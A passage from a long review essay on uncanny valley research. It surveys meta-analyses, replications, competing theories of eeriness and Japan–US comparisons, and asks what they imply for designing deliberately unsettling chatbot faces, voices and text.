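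Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, wanted to know whether liking follows Mori's curve across the robots that laboratories actually use. They collected 49 studies with 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots, all made with the Godspeed scales for anthropomorphism and likeability. They then fitted a curve in which h is the robot's humanlikeness rating:

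likeability = b₀ + b₁h + b₂h² + b₃h³

A cubic equation like this can rise, fall and rise again, so it could have followed a valley if the data had contained one. The fitted curve rose and then levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the humanlikeness scale, without ever falling. Humanlikeness explained only about 5% of the differences in liking.

This doesn't refute Mori, because the drop he predicted comes at a level of humanlikeness that hardly any of the robots reached. On a scale from 1 to 5, average humanlikeness ratings ran from 1.20 to 4.14, and almost none were above 3.5. A third of the evaluations were of NAO, a small plastic humanoid. Mara and colleagues conclude that the data can neither confirm nor reject the valley. They do reject Mori's claim that movement makes the slopes steeper, although only 19 of the evaluations were of motionless robots.

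The two meta-analyses differ mainly in what they included. Diel and colleagues accepted only experiments that tested the valley, and in many of these, researchers had chosen or distorted a figure they expected to look eerie. Mara and colleagues included whatever real robots researchers had been using, and excluded morphs, drawings and virtual characters. They also measured only liking, not eeriness. People who try to make an eerie figure therefore often succeed, while ordinary humanoid robots, whose median likeability was 3.92 out of 5, are rarely eerie by accident.

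An older review, *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015), was less favourable to Mori than either. It found the predicted valley in one of eight studies, and that study used pictures of prosthetic hands. In seven of nine studies, liking simply rose with humanlikeness. Several studies with positive results came out afterwards. For example, *Understanding the Uncanny* (Strait, Floerke and colleagues, 2017) found a clear valley when 72 people viewed pictures of 60 robots and humans.

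### Replication with pictures

*Evaluating the replicability of the uncanny valley effect* (Palomäki, Kunnari and colleagues, 2018) reports six studies with 1,343 people that tested whether a set of pictures was eerie. Ferrey, Burleigh and Fenske had made the pictures by blending a computer-drawn robot into a computer-drawn human. Palomäki's team had borrowed them because they needed eerie pictures for research on decision-making. Those experiments were inconclusive, and the team began to suspect that the pictures weren't eerie.

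In the first study, 221 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, each rated one picture of the human, the robot or one of two blends on nine traits. They rated the blends slightly more disgusting and less friendly, but these differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing nine traits at once. The blends were not reliably creepier. In a second study, with 172 visitors and an added photograph of a real person, the blends were scarier and creepier but no less friendly. No trait showed a significant effect in both studies.

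Palomäki and colleagues then used photographs of real robots instead of blended images. Viewers in earlier research had already sorted these robots by how uncanny they were. The researchers chose four, including one very humanlike robot with a high uncanniness rating, and added a photograph of a man. A sample of 125 Finns rated the uncanny robot worse on all eight traits, although the result for disgust was not significant after correction. A sample of 260 Americans recruited online also rated it worse on all eight.

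The last two studies used four pictures: Honda's friendly-looking robot Asimo, the robot Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, an existing image of Sonny with George Clooney's face, and a real man. Samples of 170 Finns and 395 Americans both rated the pair of Sonny pictures creepier and less likeable than the other two.

Palomäki and colleagues think the borrowed drawings may not have been realistic enough. They also point out that Ferrey's participants saw every picture and could compare them, whereas their own participants saw only one. A chatbot user also meets only one agent, with no others to compare it to. The photographs produced eeriness even when participants saw only one, so comparison is not essential, but a designer who tests several avatars on the same people may overestimate how odd each will seem alone.

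### The circularity problem

The successful studies have a weakness as evidence that the valley exists. Palomäki and colleagues picked a robot because people had called it uncanny, and found that other people did too. Lay and colleagues describe the general problem. Researchers assume a figure belongs in the valley because it is eerie, and viewers may find it eerie simply because it looks nearly human. Researchers can't tell whether eeriness peaks near the human end unless they measure how human the figure looks and compare it with more and less human figures. Palomäki's robot may seem eerie for another reason, such as a slack mouth or a resemblance to a corpse.

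Circularity is a bigger problem for the theory than for avatar design. A company could test fifty avatars, keep the eeriest and expect it to unsettle other people too. But the company wouldn't know why that avatar unsettled people, so it couldn't predict the effect of changing the face, voice or graphics.

To show a valley without circularity, Lay and colleagues ask researchers to do five things:

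- establish how humanlike each figure is, either by construction or through separate ratings
- cover the range with at least five levels, from clearly artificial to fully human
- measure an emotional response such as warmth or familiarity
- measure eeriness as well
- test whether the response departs from a straight line as humanlikeness rises

Only seven of the 33 studies in the review, which date from 2005 to 2016, did all five. Those seven found a valley, but not always in the same place. In several, the eeriest figures were halfway along the human-likeness scale, well short of where Mori drew the drop.

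Palomäki and colleagues set a lower minimum of three pictures, two for the hilltops and one for the bottom of the valley. Researchers can test three pictures with a contrast:

contrast = human + robot − 2 × android

If the average liking scores are 6 for the human, 5 for the robot and 3 for the android, the contrast is 6 + 5 − (2 × 3) = 5, and there is a valley. If the scores are 6, 3 and 3, the contrast is 6 + 3 − (2 × 3) = 3. That may also be statistically significant, even though people like the android as much as the robot and there is no valley. In Palomäki and colleagues' second study, a similar test gave significant results for disgust and pleasantness without a valley shape. Researchers therefore have to check that the android scores worse than both of the others. They also need more than three pictures if they don't already know where the bottom of the valley is.

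The uncanny valley can be shallow on the robot side. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025) had 29 people rate pictures of human faces, androids and mechanical robots. Ratings of liking, friendliness and ease formed the expected U shape, but on most scales androids and mechanical robots scored closer to each other than to the humans. This agrees with the smaller effect that Diel and colleagues found on that side of the valley.

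Yamaguchi (2025), in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, took 99 robot faces from a collection that grew out of Mathur and Reichling's work, rather than picking them for their eeriness. In an online survey, 207 people rated each face from −100 to 100 for humanlikeness and for how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with. Liking peaked at a humanlikeness of about −60, reached its lowest point at about 10 and then rose. The average ratings for each face correlated with those from an earlier project at .98 for humanlikeness and .88 for liking.

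This is a strong replication, with two limits. The survey included no human faces, so people spread the robots across the whole human-likeness scale. The same robots had seemed less human in the earlier project, where they appeared among real faces, so the location of the valley depends partly on what else people are looking at. The survey also used a single scale from creepy to pleasant, which couldn't separate eeriness from dislike.

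Yamaguchi also tested whether the reaction occurs when nobody asks for an opinion. In one experiment, 61 people sorted words such as "happy" and "agony" into positive and negative as fast as they could. Before each word, a robot face appeared for 150 milliseconds. A face that gives someone a bad feeling should speed up the response to a negative word and slow the response to a positive one, so the measure of a face's appeal was:

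positivity = response time for negative words − response time for positive words

These scores formed a valley when plotted against humanlikeness, as did a matching score based on errors. In another experiment, 54 people pressed the same key for robot faces and positive words in some rounds, and the same key for robot faces and negative words in others. The errors formed a valley, but the response times did not. Yamaguchi regards this as a concern because researchers normally rely on response times in such tests.

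The word-sorting result supports part of Foley's argument, which depends on a feeling that arises before anyone decides to be careful. However, each point on the curve is an average over dozens of people, so the experiment can't show how many of them felt anything.

### Agents that people talk to

Most of the evidence for the valley comes from still pictures, many of them of robots. Yamaguchi says that most studies have used static images, as did the experiments by Palomäki and colleagues, Strait and colleagues, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, and Yamaguchi. The meta-analysis by Mara and colleagues covers mainly moving robots and found no valley, although that may be because few of them looked very human. In the other meta-analysis, the face-to-face encounters come from one paper and showed no significant effect.

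Researchers at the University of Bucharest reviewed the evidence on animated characters that hold a conversation in *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025). They excluded experiments in which people only looked at pictures or watched videos, which cut nearly 22,000 search results to 29 studies with 4,153 users. The average interaction lasted 11 minutes. The researchers judged the effect present in eight studies and unclear in the other 21. They rated the quality of 17 studies as weak and 12 as moderate, and none as strong.

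Better studies of the same kind would not have settled the matter. Only three of the 29 studies measured humanlikeness, attractiveness and uncanniness together. The reviewers had also excluded characters that looked like machines or pets, which removed the artificial end of Mori's axis, so the remaining studies could not show the whole valley.

Some individual results in *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* would still interest a designer. Yin and colleagues found that a character that talked about its own feelings, such as hunger, was more uncanny than one that recognized the user's hunger. This suggests that a company could make an agent more unsettling through its words alone. Song and Shin found that a hyper-realistic version of a celebrity was less uncanny than a cartoonish one, the opposite of what a designer following Mori would expect. In an experiment by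 Zheleva and colleagues, users who found a character uncanny kept looking it in the eye. A warning feeling that doesn't change what people do would be of little use to Foley.

#### Voices

The evidence on voices is much weaker than the evidence on faces. Diel and colleagues found that distorting a human voice had a smaller effect than morphing a face, and they note that voice distortion lacks research. Mismatching a figure and its voice, such as giving a human-looking character a synthetic voice, had no significant effect overall.

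An odd voice may also merely annoy people. In one of the conversational studies, about 68% of the people who talked to an agent without emotion complained of its "irritating, bland voice tone" and described it as patronizing. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* counts this as uncanniness, but the comments describe irritation. A listener who finds a voice patronizing may reject a correct warning without finding the speaker eerie.

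#### Text

Neither meta-analysis covers text chatbots. All ten techniques in the table alter something that people see or hear, and Mara and colleagues excluded robots that participants had only read about. The nearest evidence comes from work that Diel and colleagues left out because it wasn't designed to reproduce the valley. Gray and Wegner (2012), whose materials included a written account of a supercomputer, found that people were unnerved by a machine with conscious experiences, an effect called the uncanny valley of mind. Appel and colleagues replicated their findings in 2020. These findings may not apply to everyday chatbot use, because reading about a machine takes a minute and involves no task, while someone who uses a chatbot every day has a task to finish and has grown used to its manner.

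#### Generated faces and video

Both meta-analyses also predate the current generation of AI. Mara and colleagues included studies up to December 2020, and Diel and colleagues searched in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Applying their results to generated video or cloned voices means extrapolating from older, cruder humanlike figures.

The best evidence on generated faces may come from *Virtual Faces Evoke Only a Weak Uncanny Valley Effect* (Kätsyri, de Gelder and Takala, 2019), which reports three experiments using carefully matched painted and computer-generated faces that ranged from artificial to realistic. The valley was weak, and Diel and colleagues describe the overall result as a slope, with liking rising as the faces became more human. If that holds for today's generated faces, realism alone will seldom make them eerie, which is close to Foley's complaint that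 AI has passed through the valley. A designer who wanted a face to cause unease would have to add a flaw on purpose. Distorting the face had the largest effect in the table, but four papers give little guidance on how far to distort a face so that it bothers most users slightly and frightens none.

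## What causes eeriness, and what each cause predicts

Researchers can make a face eerie by distorting it, but they disagree about why the distortion bothers people. The reason matters because it affects what uneasy people do next. If the woman with high blood pressure dislikes the odd voice only because its vowels are too long, she has no particular reason to doubt what it says about her tablets, but if she dislikes it because it seems to be faking concern for her, she has a reason to doubt everything it says.

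### Details that look wrong

The explanation closest to Mori's own is perceptual mismatch, the idea that a figure becomes eerie when some of its features look human and others do not, as when a face has human skin but artificial eyes. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tested this idea on 548 people in three rounds of experiments. They used pictures of humans, animals and objects that ranged from computer-animated to real, and changed the realism of some features without changing the rest. In human faces, they treated the eyes, eyelashes and mouth as one set of features and the skin, nose and eyebrows as the other. Humans and animals with inconsistent features looked eerier and colder, but objects did not.

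The effect of mismatch alone was small. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, report from the same work that halving the realism of only the eyes and mouth raised eeriness by 0.26 standard deviations, while halving the realism of the whole face raised it by 0.72. A face that is equally unrealistic all over has no mismatch between its features, so something besides mismatch probably contributed to the eeriness. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* found good support for mismatch in 2015, but the later meta-analysis by Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman found no significant overall effect in experiments that mixed features from more and less humanlike faces. Makeup is an everyday counterexample, since it leaves some parts of a face looking less real than others but makes women more attractive.

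A related theory is that eeriness comes from atypical features, meaning ones far from the norm for their kind, even if every feature is equally realistic. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, viewers were more averse to atypical robots and people than to ordinary-looking ones. But many atypical faces are appealing. Slightly enlarged eyes make a face more attractive, and so does the unusual symmetry that results from averaging many faces. The theory therefore needs to specify which atypical features disturb people.

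Eeriness may arise from configural processing, in which people recognize a face largely from the arrangement of its parts. Because every face has two eyes above a nose above a mouth, people learn to notice small differences in spacing, and years of practice make them quick to detect a wrong arrangement. In the Thatcher illusion, turning the eyes and mouth upside down within an upright face makes it look grotesque. Turning the whole picture over then makes the face look almost normal, because people read upside-down faces mainly part by part.

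On this account, a flaw should disturb people more in something they have seen often. That fits the finding that the same error in proportions is eerier in a realistic face than in a less realistic one. People also have a lifetime of practice with voices, so a misplaced pause might bother them for the same reason, but that is a guess from experiments on pictures.

### Doubt about what the thing is

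In 1906 the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch attributed the uncanny to doubt about whether something is alive. Modern versions of his idea, called category ambiguity, hold that a figure is eerie when people cannot easily class it as human or machine. *Stimulus-category competition, inhibition, and affective devaluation* (Ferrey, Burleigh and Fenske, 2015) proposes that when a picture fits two categories, the viewer has to suppress one to settle on the other, and this suppression makes the viewer like the picture less. If so, any two competing categories should have the same effect, even if neither is human.

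*Understanding the Uncanny* gives category ambiguity some support, because its viewers were averse to ambiguous figures as well as atypical ones. The strongest evidence against it comes from MacDorman and Chattopadhyay, who asked people to categorize pictures as well as rate them and found that the most ambiguous pictures were not the eeriest. People can also find something eerie when they have no doubt about what it is, such as a skeleton. And Palomäki and colleagues did not find that the robot-human blends made by Ferrey's team were reliably creepy.

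Another theory, novelty avoidance, is that people avoid things that fit no category they know, as they might avoid a stranger. In one study, people who reported being more inhibited by possible threats rated humanlike figures as eerier.

### Mismatch and ambiguity in one equation

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, treat mismatch and ambiguity as two sources of surprise. Their model starts with an observer who has a rough idea of how humanlike a typical robot looks and how humanlike a typical person looks, on a scale where the robot is at 0 and the person at 10. For each category, the observer's score for a new figure is:

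score = −½ ln(2πV) − (y − m)² ÷ 2V

Here y is how humanlike the figure looks and m is the typical value for the category. V is the observer's uncertainty, the sum of how much the observer expects members of the category to vary and how unclear the view is. The last term matters most, and is a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the figure and what the observer expected.

The observer then decides how likely the figure is to be a robot or a human. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives more weight to whichever category fits better. The final affinity is a weighted average:

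affinity = P(robot) × robot score + P(human) × human score

In their simulation, Honda and colleagues set V at 12 for robots and 3 for humans, because people expect robots to vary more. A typical robot then has an affinity of about −2.2 and a typical person about −1.5. A figure at 6 on the scale has an affinity of −3.7 if it is a robot and −4.1 if it is a human. The observer thinks it is 62% likely to be a robot, so the weighted average is −3.8. The uncanny valley is this drop below the affinity for a typical robot or a typical person.

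A second version of the model adds movement. It applies a penalty proportional to the square of the gap between how humanlike a figure looks and how humanlike its movement is, so a gap of 4 points carries four times the penalty of a gap of 2. Researchers can use this formula to compare an in-between face with a realistic face that moves stiffly, which they could not do with Mori's hand-drawn curve.

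Honda and colleagues tested only part of this. Thirty-three adults looked at a robot for seven seconds, then at a blend of a robot's face and a human one, and rated how familiar the blend felt. Either picture could be blurred. As the model predicted, the middle blends felt less familiar, and blurring the blend made this dip shallower. The model also predicted that blurring the robot would give people vaguer expectations and so make them more tolerant of in-between faces. It did not, and ratings were higher when the robot had been shown clearly.

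The test covers less than the model does. Participants rated familiarity rather than eeriness, and Honda and colleagues recruited only people without strong resistance to humanoid robots. The test used still pictures, so it could not check the penalty for mismatched movement. Because the model turns both mismatch and ambiguity into surprise, a good fit would not show which one had caused the unease.

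### Signs of danger

Threat-avoidance theories develop Mori's remark about self-preservation. A figure with greyish skin or a slack face may resemble someone ill or dead, and people may have evolved to avoid those who look that way. The more human the figure looks, the stronger the reaction should be, because people catch diseases more easily from genetically similar organisms. People who are easily disgusted also tend to be more sensitive to the uncanny valley. MacDorman and Entezari (2015) defined this sensitivity as rating androids eerier and colder than other people do.

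Experiments that use corpses or zombies are poor evidence for this theory. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* points out that people would recoil from a corpse or zombie wherever it fell on Mori's scale, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of human likeness from the effect of horror.

Psychopathy avoidance explains eeriness as a reaction to someone whose character may make them dangerous. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment in which Tinwell and colleagues removed movement from the upper part of animated faces. Viewers found these characters the most uncanny, and the more psychopathic a character seemed to them, the more uncanny they found it. A smile under a motionless brow may look like an attempt to hide something. A chatbot that expresses sympathy in slightly the wrong tone could give the same impression,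 although the experiment did not involve conversation.

### Nine theories and fifty pictures

Most experiments test one explanation at a time. Diel and MacDorman compared nine groups of theories by asking 136 people, whom they recruited online, to rate the same 50 pictures. There were five pictures in each of ten classes:

- human faces, cat faces and houses
- the same three with features turned upside down, as in the Thatcher illusion (for houses, the door and windows)
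- human faces with extremely distorted proportions
- people with severe facial disfigurement
- diseased body parts
- greebles, which are invented computer-drawn objects that belong to no familiar category

Participants rated each picture on scales from 0 to 100, and Diel and MacDorman averaged three of the scales, such as creepy–bland, into an eeriness score. The results matched all nine of their predictions. Turning features upside down added 49 points to the eeriness of a human face, 31 to a cat's and 13 to a house's. Two of the predictions were about the differences between these increases. Distorted proportions and facial disfigurement each added more than 50 points compared with ordinary faces, and diseased body parts added 42. Greebles were 27 points eerier than ordinary humans, cats and houses taken together.

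Every effect appeared, so each theory's score is the number of effects it could have predicted. Diel and MacDorman tested some theories in both a general form and a form that gives a special role to humanlike or living things.

| Theory | Source of eeriness | Effects predicted, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Configural processing | Familiar parts in the wrong arrangement | 8 |
| Atypicality, extended form | Unusual features, especially in humanlike things | 8 |
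| Threat avoidance | Signs of disease or danger in people and animals | 7 |
| Atypicality, general form | Unusual features in anything | 6 |
| Perceptual mismatch, general form | Features that do not belong together | 6 |
| Perceptual mismatch, extended form | The same, especially in humanlike things | 6 |
| Category uncertainty, extended form | Doubt about whether something is human, living or real | 5 |
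| Novelty avoidance | Things that fit no known category | 5 |
| Mate selection | Signs that a potential partner is unhealthy | 5 |
| Psychopathy avoidance | Signs of a cold or manipulative person | 5 |
| Category uncertainty, general form | Doubt about any category | 3 |
| Empathy | Feeling for something known to be lifeless | Main prediction failed |

An upside-down door made a house look eerier. This was the strongest evidence against theories that attribute eeriness to avoiding disease, choosing mates or detecting psychopaths, since none of these applies to houses. Eeriness therefore doesn't require anything humanlike, although human likeness strengthens it. The empathy theory failed a separate test, since people with greater capacity for empathy did not find the pictures eerier. The results for Greebles, which are unfamiliar computer-generated objects, were hard to explain with any theory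 except novelty avoidance.

The scores favour configural processing more than the evidence warrants. Five of the nine predictions concern the upside-down features, a manipulation that psychologists already used to study configural processing. Diel and MacDorman acknowledge that the totals depend on which pictures and predictions they chose, and that one effect may have several causes, so a theory that predicts fewer effects isn't necessarily false. Most importantly for designers, none of the ten classes contained a robot, an animated character or anything that moved or spoke. The experiment shows what makes a still picture eerie, but an agent that speaks may disturb people for other reasons too.

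### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argue that people are unnerved by the mind they sense in a machine. Psychologists call such judgements mind perception and divide them into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. People are used to machines with some agency but strongly expect them to lack experience, so a machine that seems able to suffer or be afraid unnerves them.

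The first of their three experiments involved 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a twelve-second video of a humanlike robot called Kaspar, filmed either from the front, showing its face, or from behind, showing only its wiring and electrical parts. People who saw the face reported slightly more unease (1.77 versus 1.32 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also thought the robot more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning. The difference in perceived capacity to feel statistically accounted for part of the difference in unease.

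In the second experiment, which used no face, 45 people read about an imaginary supercomputer. Average unease was 1.22 among those who read that it was merely powerful, 1.36 among those who read that it could plan and control itself, and 3.27 among those who read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man. He was more unnerving when described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than when described as normal (1.88) or unable to plan (1.98).

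Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found the same order in online experiments with written descriptions of new robots. Robots that could feel were the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan, then robots that were only tools. Gray and Wegner suggested that a chatbot that conveys emotions might be unnerving too.

#### The uncanny valley of mind

Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler named this idea the uncanny valley of mind after an experiment in which 92 people watched two characters have an emotional and empathic conversation in virtual reality. Everyone saw the same recorded scene, but the researchers told some people that humans controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also varied whether they described the characters as following a script or acting on their own. People found the characters eerier when they believed them to be autonomous AI. They rated the characters'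 human likeness and attractiveness about the same in every version, so the belief alone must have produced the difference.

This result complicates the proposal to label AI clearly. People who see a label learn that no human is behind the empathy, and that belief made these characters eerier. A clearly artificial agent could therefore be unsettling if it were too warm. A plain manner would reduce the risk.

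#### Looks against minds

MacDorman challenged the mind-perception account in 2024 with a meta-regression, which combines the results of many studies and estimates which of their features go with larger or smaller effects. According to a summary in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), a machine's appearance often affected eeriness more than the feelings ascribed to it in a description, and such descriptions had a negligible effect when people could also see the machine. The supercomputer in Gray and Wegner's experiment may have been so unnerving partly because readers had only a description of it. MacDorman still thinks mind perception matters for AI without a body, which includes most chatbots.

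Other findings also suggest that appearance contributes to eeriness separately from perceived mind. In a doctoral thesis, Ratajczyk varied both appearance and type of mind in virtual reality and found that appearance mattered more. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) reports that people found one robot creepier than two plainer ones, although they attributed about the same amount of mind to all three. Gray and Wegner accept that mind perception cannot be the only cause, since monkeys also avoid nearly realistic faces and probably don't attribute feelings to machines.

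On the other hand, Jang and colleagues mention an experiment in which people found humanoid robots less uncanny after the experimenters led them to see the robots as unable to feel. Looks and apparent feelings probably both contribute to eeriness, and the balance probably depends on how much of the agent people can see.

Jang and colleagues tested the two together with 193 university students, who completed a short, scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked either like a machine or like a human. The counsellor said nothing about itself, disclosed a little, or described deep emotions of its own. Students' ratings of the humanlike counsellor generally rose as it disclosed more. With the machinelike one, feelings of intimacy and of being with somebody were highest after a little disclosure and fell after a lot, and ratings of trust and authenticity tended the same way. Students did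 not consider the deeper disclosures more inappropriate, so inappropriateness does not explain the fall.

The pattern resembles an uncanny valley, but the students did not rate eeriness. It also does not fit Gray and Wegner's explanation well. If the counsellor's disclosures had convinced students that a machine could feel, the machinelike counsellor should have seemed more human as it disclosed more. Instead it seemed less human, and this went with lower intimacy and trust. A mismatch between its deeply emotional language and its mechanical appearance is the simpler explanation. A designer could apparently make people hold back from a chatbot by giving it a robot's face and having it talk a lot about its feelings.

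### A threat to being human

Many people, especially in Western societies, think that reasoning, emotion, empathy and creativity make humans special, an idea with a three-thousand-year history in the Abrahamic religions. In *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, Stein and MacDorman suggest that machines that appear to have these abilities might be disturbing because they threaten that special position. They may also threaten people's jobs. The unease would then be partly resentment, and it would depend on the observer's beliefs as much as on the machine.

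Ratajczyk's thesis gives this theory some support, because people's beliefs about the uniqueness of human nature affected how strongly they experienced the uncanny valley. But a threat to human identity cannot explain eeriness in general. Researchers have found the uncanny valley in infants and monkeys, who have no beliefs about humanity's place in the world, and an upside-down door can seem eerie without threatening anyone's identity. Diel and MacDorman left this theory out of their comparison, so it has no score to compare with the others. The theory is most plausible for capable AI whose face, voice and manner have nothing wrong with them.

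### From cause to behaviour

Most of these experiments recorded how people felt, and hardly any recorded behavior, so the last column of the table is inferred from each explanation. The exception is the loss of trust and intimacy in the row on mind perception. Jang and colleagues measured that loss, but only through ratings, and its cause remains unclear.

| Cause of eeriness | What sets it off | What people would probably do |
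|---|---|---|
| Mismatched, atypical or wrongly arranged features | A flaw in a face, voice or movement | Dislike the presentation but perhaps still believe the content |
| Category ambiguity | Doubt about whether the speaker is human | Try to find out, then relax |
| Novelty avoidance | Something unlike anything familiar | Hold back until it becomes familiar |
| Disease or death cues | Signs of sickness or decay | Keep away |
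| Psychopathy avoidance | Emotion that seems false | Suspect the agent's motives |
| Mind perception | Signs that a machine can feel | Hesitate to harm it; possibly trust it less and feel less close to it |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | A machine that matches people at something they prize | Resent it, reject it or attack it |

Foley wants eeriness to make people check an answer, but most of these causes give them little reason to. Someone who hears an odd vowel might still trust the voice less because they dislike it. In Diel and MacDorman's experiment, people also rated distorted faces as colder on a scale that included dishonesty. A flawed face may therefore make a speaker seem less honest, although the raters saw only silent pictures.

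If eeriness comes from category ambiguity, it would lead people to check whether an agent is human instead of whether it is reliable. Someone who isn't sure whether she is talking to a person can settle the question by asking, and then has no more reason to be uneasy. A compulsory label would remove both her doubt and any protection it gave her. The buzz that Schneier and Raghavan propose adding to AI voices would do the same.

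Disease cues would make people back away, as Mori thought. The effect should be weak for a voice and even weaker for text, because neither has a body that could be ill.

The psychopathy-avoidance explanation fits Foley best. A user who senses that a chatbot's sympathy is false has a reason to doubt its flattery, its product recommendations and its encouragement to keep talking. That doubt might weaken an emotional attachment or protect her from manipulation. It would help less with errors that involve no deception, such as a wrong medication dose. It might also lead her to reject a true warning because she thinks the chatbot is scheming.

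When an AI seems eerie because it appears to have a mind, people may also feel moral concern for it. Gray and Wegner note that people tend to grant rights to things they think can feel, and Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, connect seeing a mind in a robot with giving it moral status. Someone could therefore find a chatbot that acts frightened creepy and still feel guilty about deleting it. A designer who unsettles people by making an AI talk about its feelings might encourage the belief in machine consciousness that Suleyman wants to prevent.

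The threat to human distinctiveness is the most likely of these causes to lead to hostility, because it gives people something to defend. Design changes would probably affect it in the opposite way from the other causes. Making a chatbot clumsier or stranger might reassure people who feel that machines are overtaking them, while making it more capable and fluent could anger them even if its voice and face had no flaws. If so, the critics' fear of abuse applies less to Foley's slightly odd chatbot than to a polished one that seems to replace people.

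A single agent can set off several of these reactions at once. If an agent with a stiff face says it is lonely, its expression doesn't match its words, and it may seem both insincere and able to suffer. One user may pity it while another insults it. Someone who rates it "creepy" could be reporting any of these reactions, so people might behave quite differently toward two agents with the same eeriness score.

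## Who finds agents eerie, and for how long

Foley's proposal can protect most users only if they find the same voice or face unsettling and still do after months of use. Culture and age both seem to change the reaction, although most of the evidence again comes from studies that used pictures. Hardly any studies have measured how long the reaction lasts.

### Japan and the United States

Western journalists often describe Japan as a country that loves robots. The usual explanations are Shinto, which holds that spirits can live in objects, and Astro Boy, a comic-book robot who feels human emotions and fights crime. According to the Shinto explanation, a robot can have a spirit just as a stone can, so a machine with a human face should not threaten anyone's idea of what a person is.

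MacDorman points out that Japanese writers have also warned against artificial humans. Chikamatsu told of a court lady who could see the man she loved only through slits in a bamboo blind. She ordered a wooden statue that matched him down to his pores and the number of his teeth. Up close, she found it vacant and eerie, and her passion for the man cooled as well.

MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. The Japanese academics had read about, watched, touched and built robots far more often, but their attitudes were not very different. Both groups preferred people to robots, and the men's averages were only 0.47 points apart on a seven-point scale. In a timed sorting test, both groups found it easier to pair pleasant words with humans than with robots, to about the same degree.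 Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so more strongly. Japanese roboticists the researchers interviewed often cited Shinto as a reason for their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing that objects have spirits.

The Japanese sample was 95% male, which limits the comparison. A bigger limitation here is that the robots appeared only as silhouettes, all of them humanoid. The survey measured how people felt about robots in general, which corresponds to the height of Mori's whole curve. An unsettling design depends on how far the curve falls:

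drop = comfort with a plainly artificial robot − comfort with a nearly human robot

People in one country may like robots less than people in another, yet their liking may drop less as robots become more humanlike. Comparing the drops requires showing people in both countries robots that vary in humanlikeness, which few researchers have done. Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, found that earlier research was mostly surveys, with two experiments, neither of which varied how human the robots looked. One of these, *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan* (2017), used written stories and found Americans more comfortable overall than Japanese participants. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, also criticize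 this literature for its confusion and reliance on questionnaires.

Castelo and Sarvary ran three experiments. They asked people how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with a robot, and reversed the scores to get a comfort rating from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, each of 393 people saw one of three home robots. Americans gave the simple robot Kuri 7.20 and Nadine, an android with skin and hair, 4.87, a drop of 2.33 points. Japanese participants gave them 6.22 and 5.47, a drop of 0.75 that was not statistically significant. Americans were more comfortable than Japanese participants with the simple robot and less comfortable with the android. A survey about robots in general would have detected only the first difference.

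The second experiment added a photograph of the woman Nadine was modelled on. Some participants learned that she was human, while others read that she was a robot.

| Picture | Americans' comfort | Japanese participants' comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, described as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri, a simple robot | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine, an android | 3.34 | 5.19 |

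Human likeness reduced comfort among both Americans and Japanese people in Castelo and Sarvary's second experiment, although they summarize their work as showing an effect only among Americans. From Kuri to Nadine, comfort fell significantly among Japanese participants, by 1.78 points, about half the American drop of 3.43. The first experiment may have missed the Japanese drop because its Japanese group was small (143 people divided among three robots) and answered in English. The second used a Japanese questionnaire.

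The results for the photograph suggest that eeriness can come from how a face is labelled as well as how it is designed. Calling the woman a robot lowered her rating by 3.74 points among Americans and 1.74 among Japanese participants, although the picture had not changed. Labelling a flawless generated face as AI might therefore cause some unease by itself, and more in the United States than in Japan.

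A robot's apparent feelings had opposite effects in the United States and Japan. In the third experiment, 403 people read about Pepper, a customer-service robot. Americans were less comfortable when they read that it could understand and express emotions (5.86, against 6.78 when it could not). Japanese participants were more comfortable with the emotional version (5.64 against 5.02), though that difference was only just significant after adjusting for age and gender. Japanese participants also rated robots as having more of a soul than Americans did (2.93 against 0.71 on a scale of about ten points). If these results carry over to chatbots, a company that tried to unsettle people by having its chatbot talk about its feelings might make it more appealing in Japan.

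An older experiment found the opposite for appearance. Bartneck (2008), in *Who like androids more*, showed 112 American and Japanese participants 18 pictures, from toy robots to photographs of fashion models, and told them that every picture showed a robot. Americans liked the faces slightly more as they became more human, while Japanese participants preferred the toys and simple humanoids and liked the androids less than Americans did.

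The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Bartneck asked how nice, friendly, kind and pleasant each face was. Someone can find an attractive face pleasant and still not want a robot with that face at home. Bartneck also chose only reasonably beautiful women, so that differences in beauty would not distort the results. Castelo and Sarvary's question is closer to eeriness, so their finding of a shallower drop in Japan deserves more weight. But that finding rests on a single android and on pictures, and Castelo and Sarvary stress that there were many individual exceptions in both countries.

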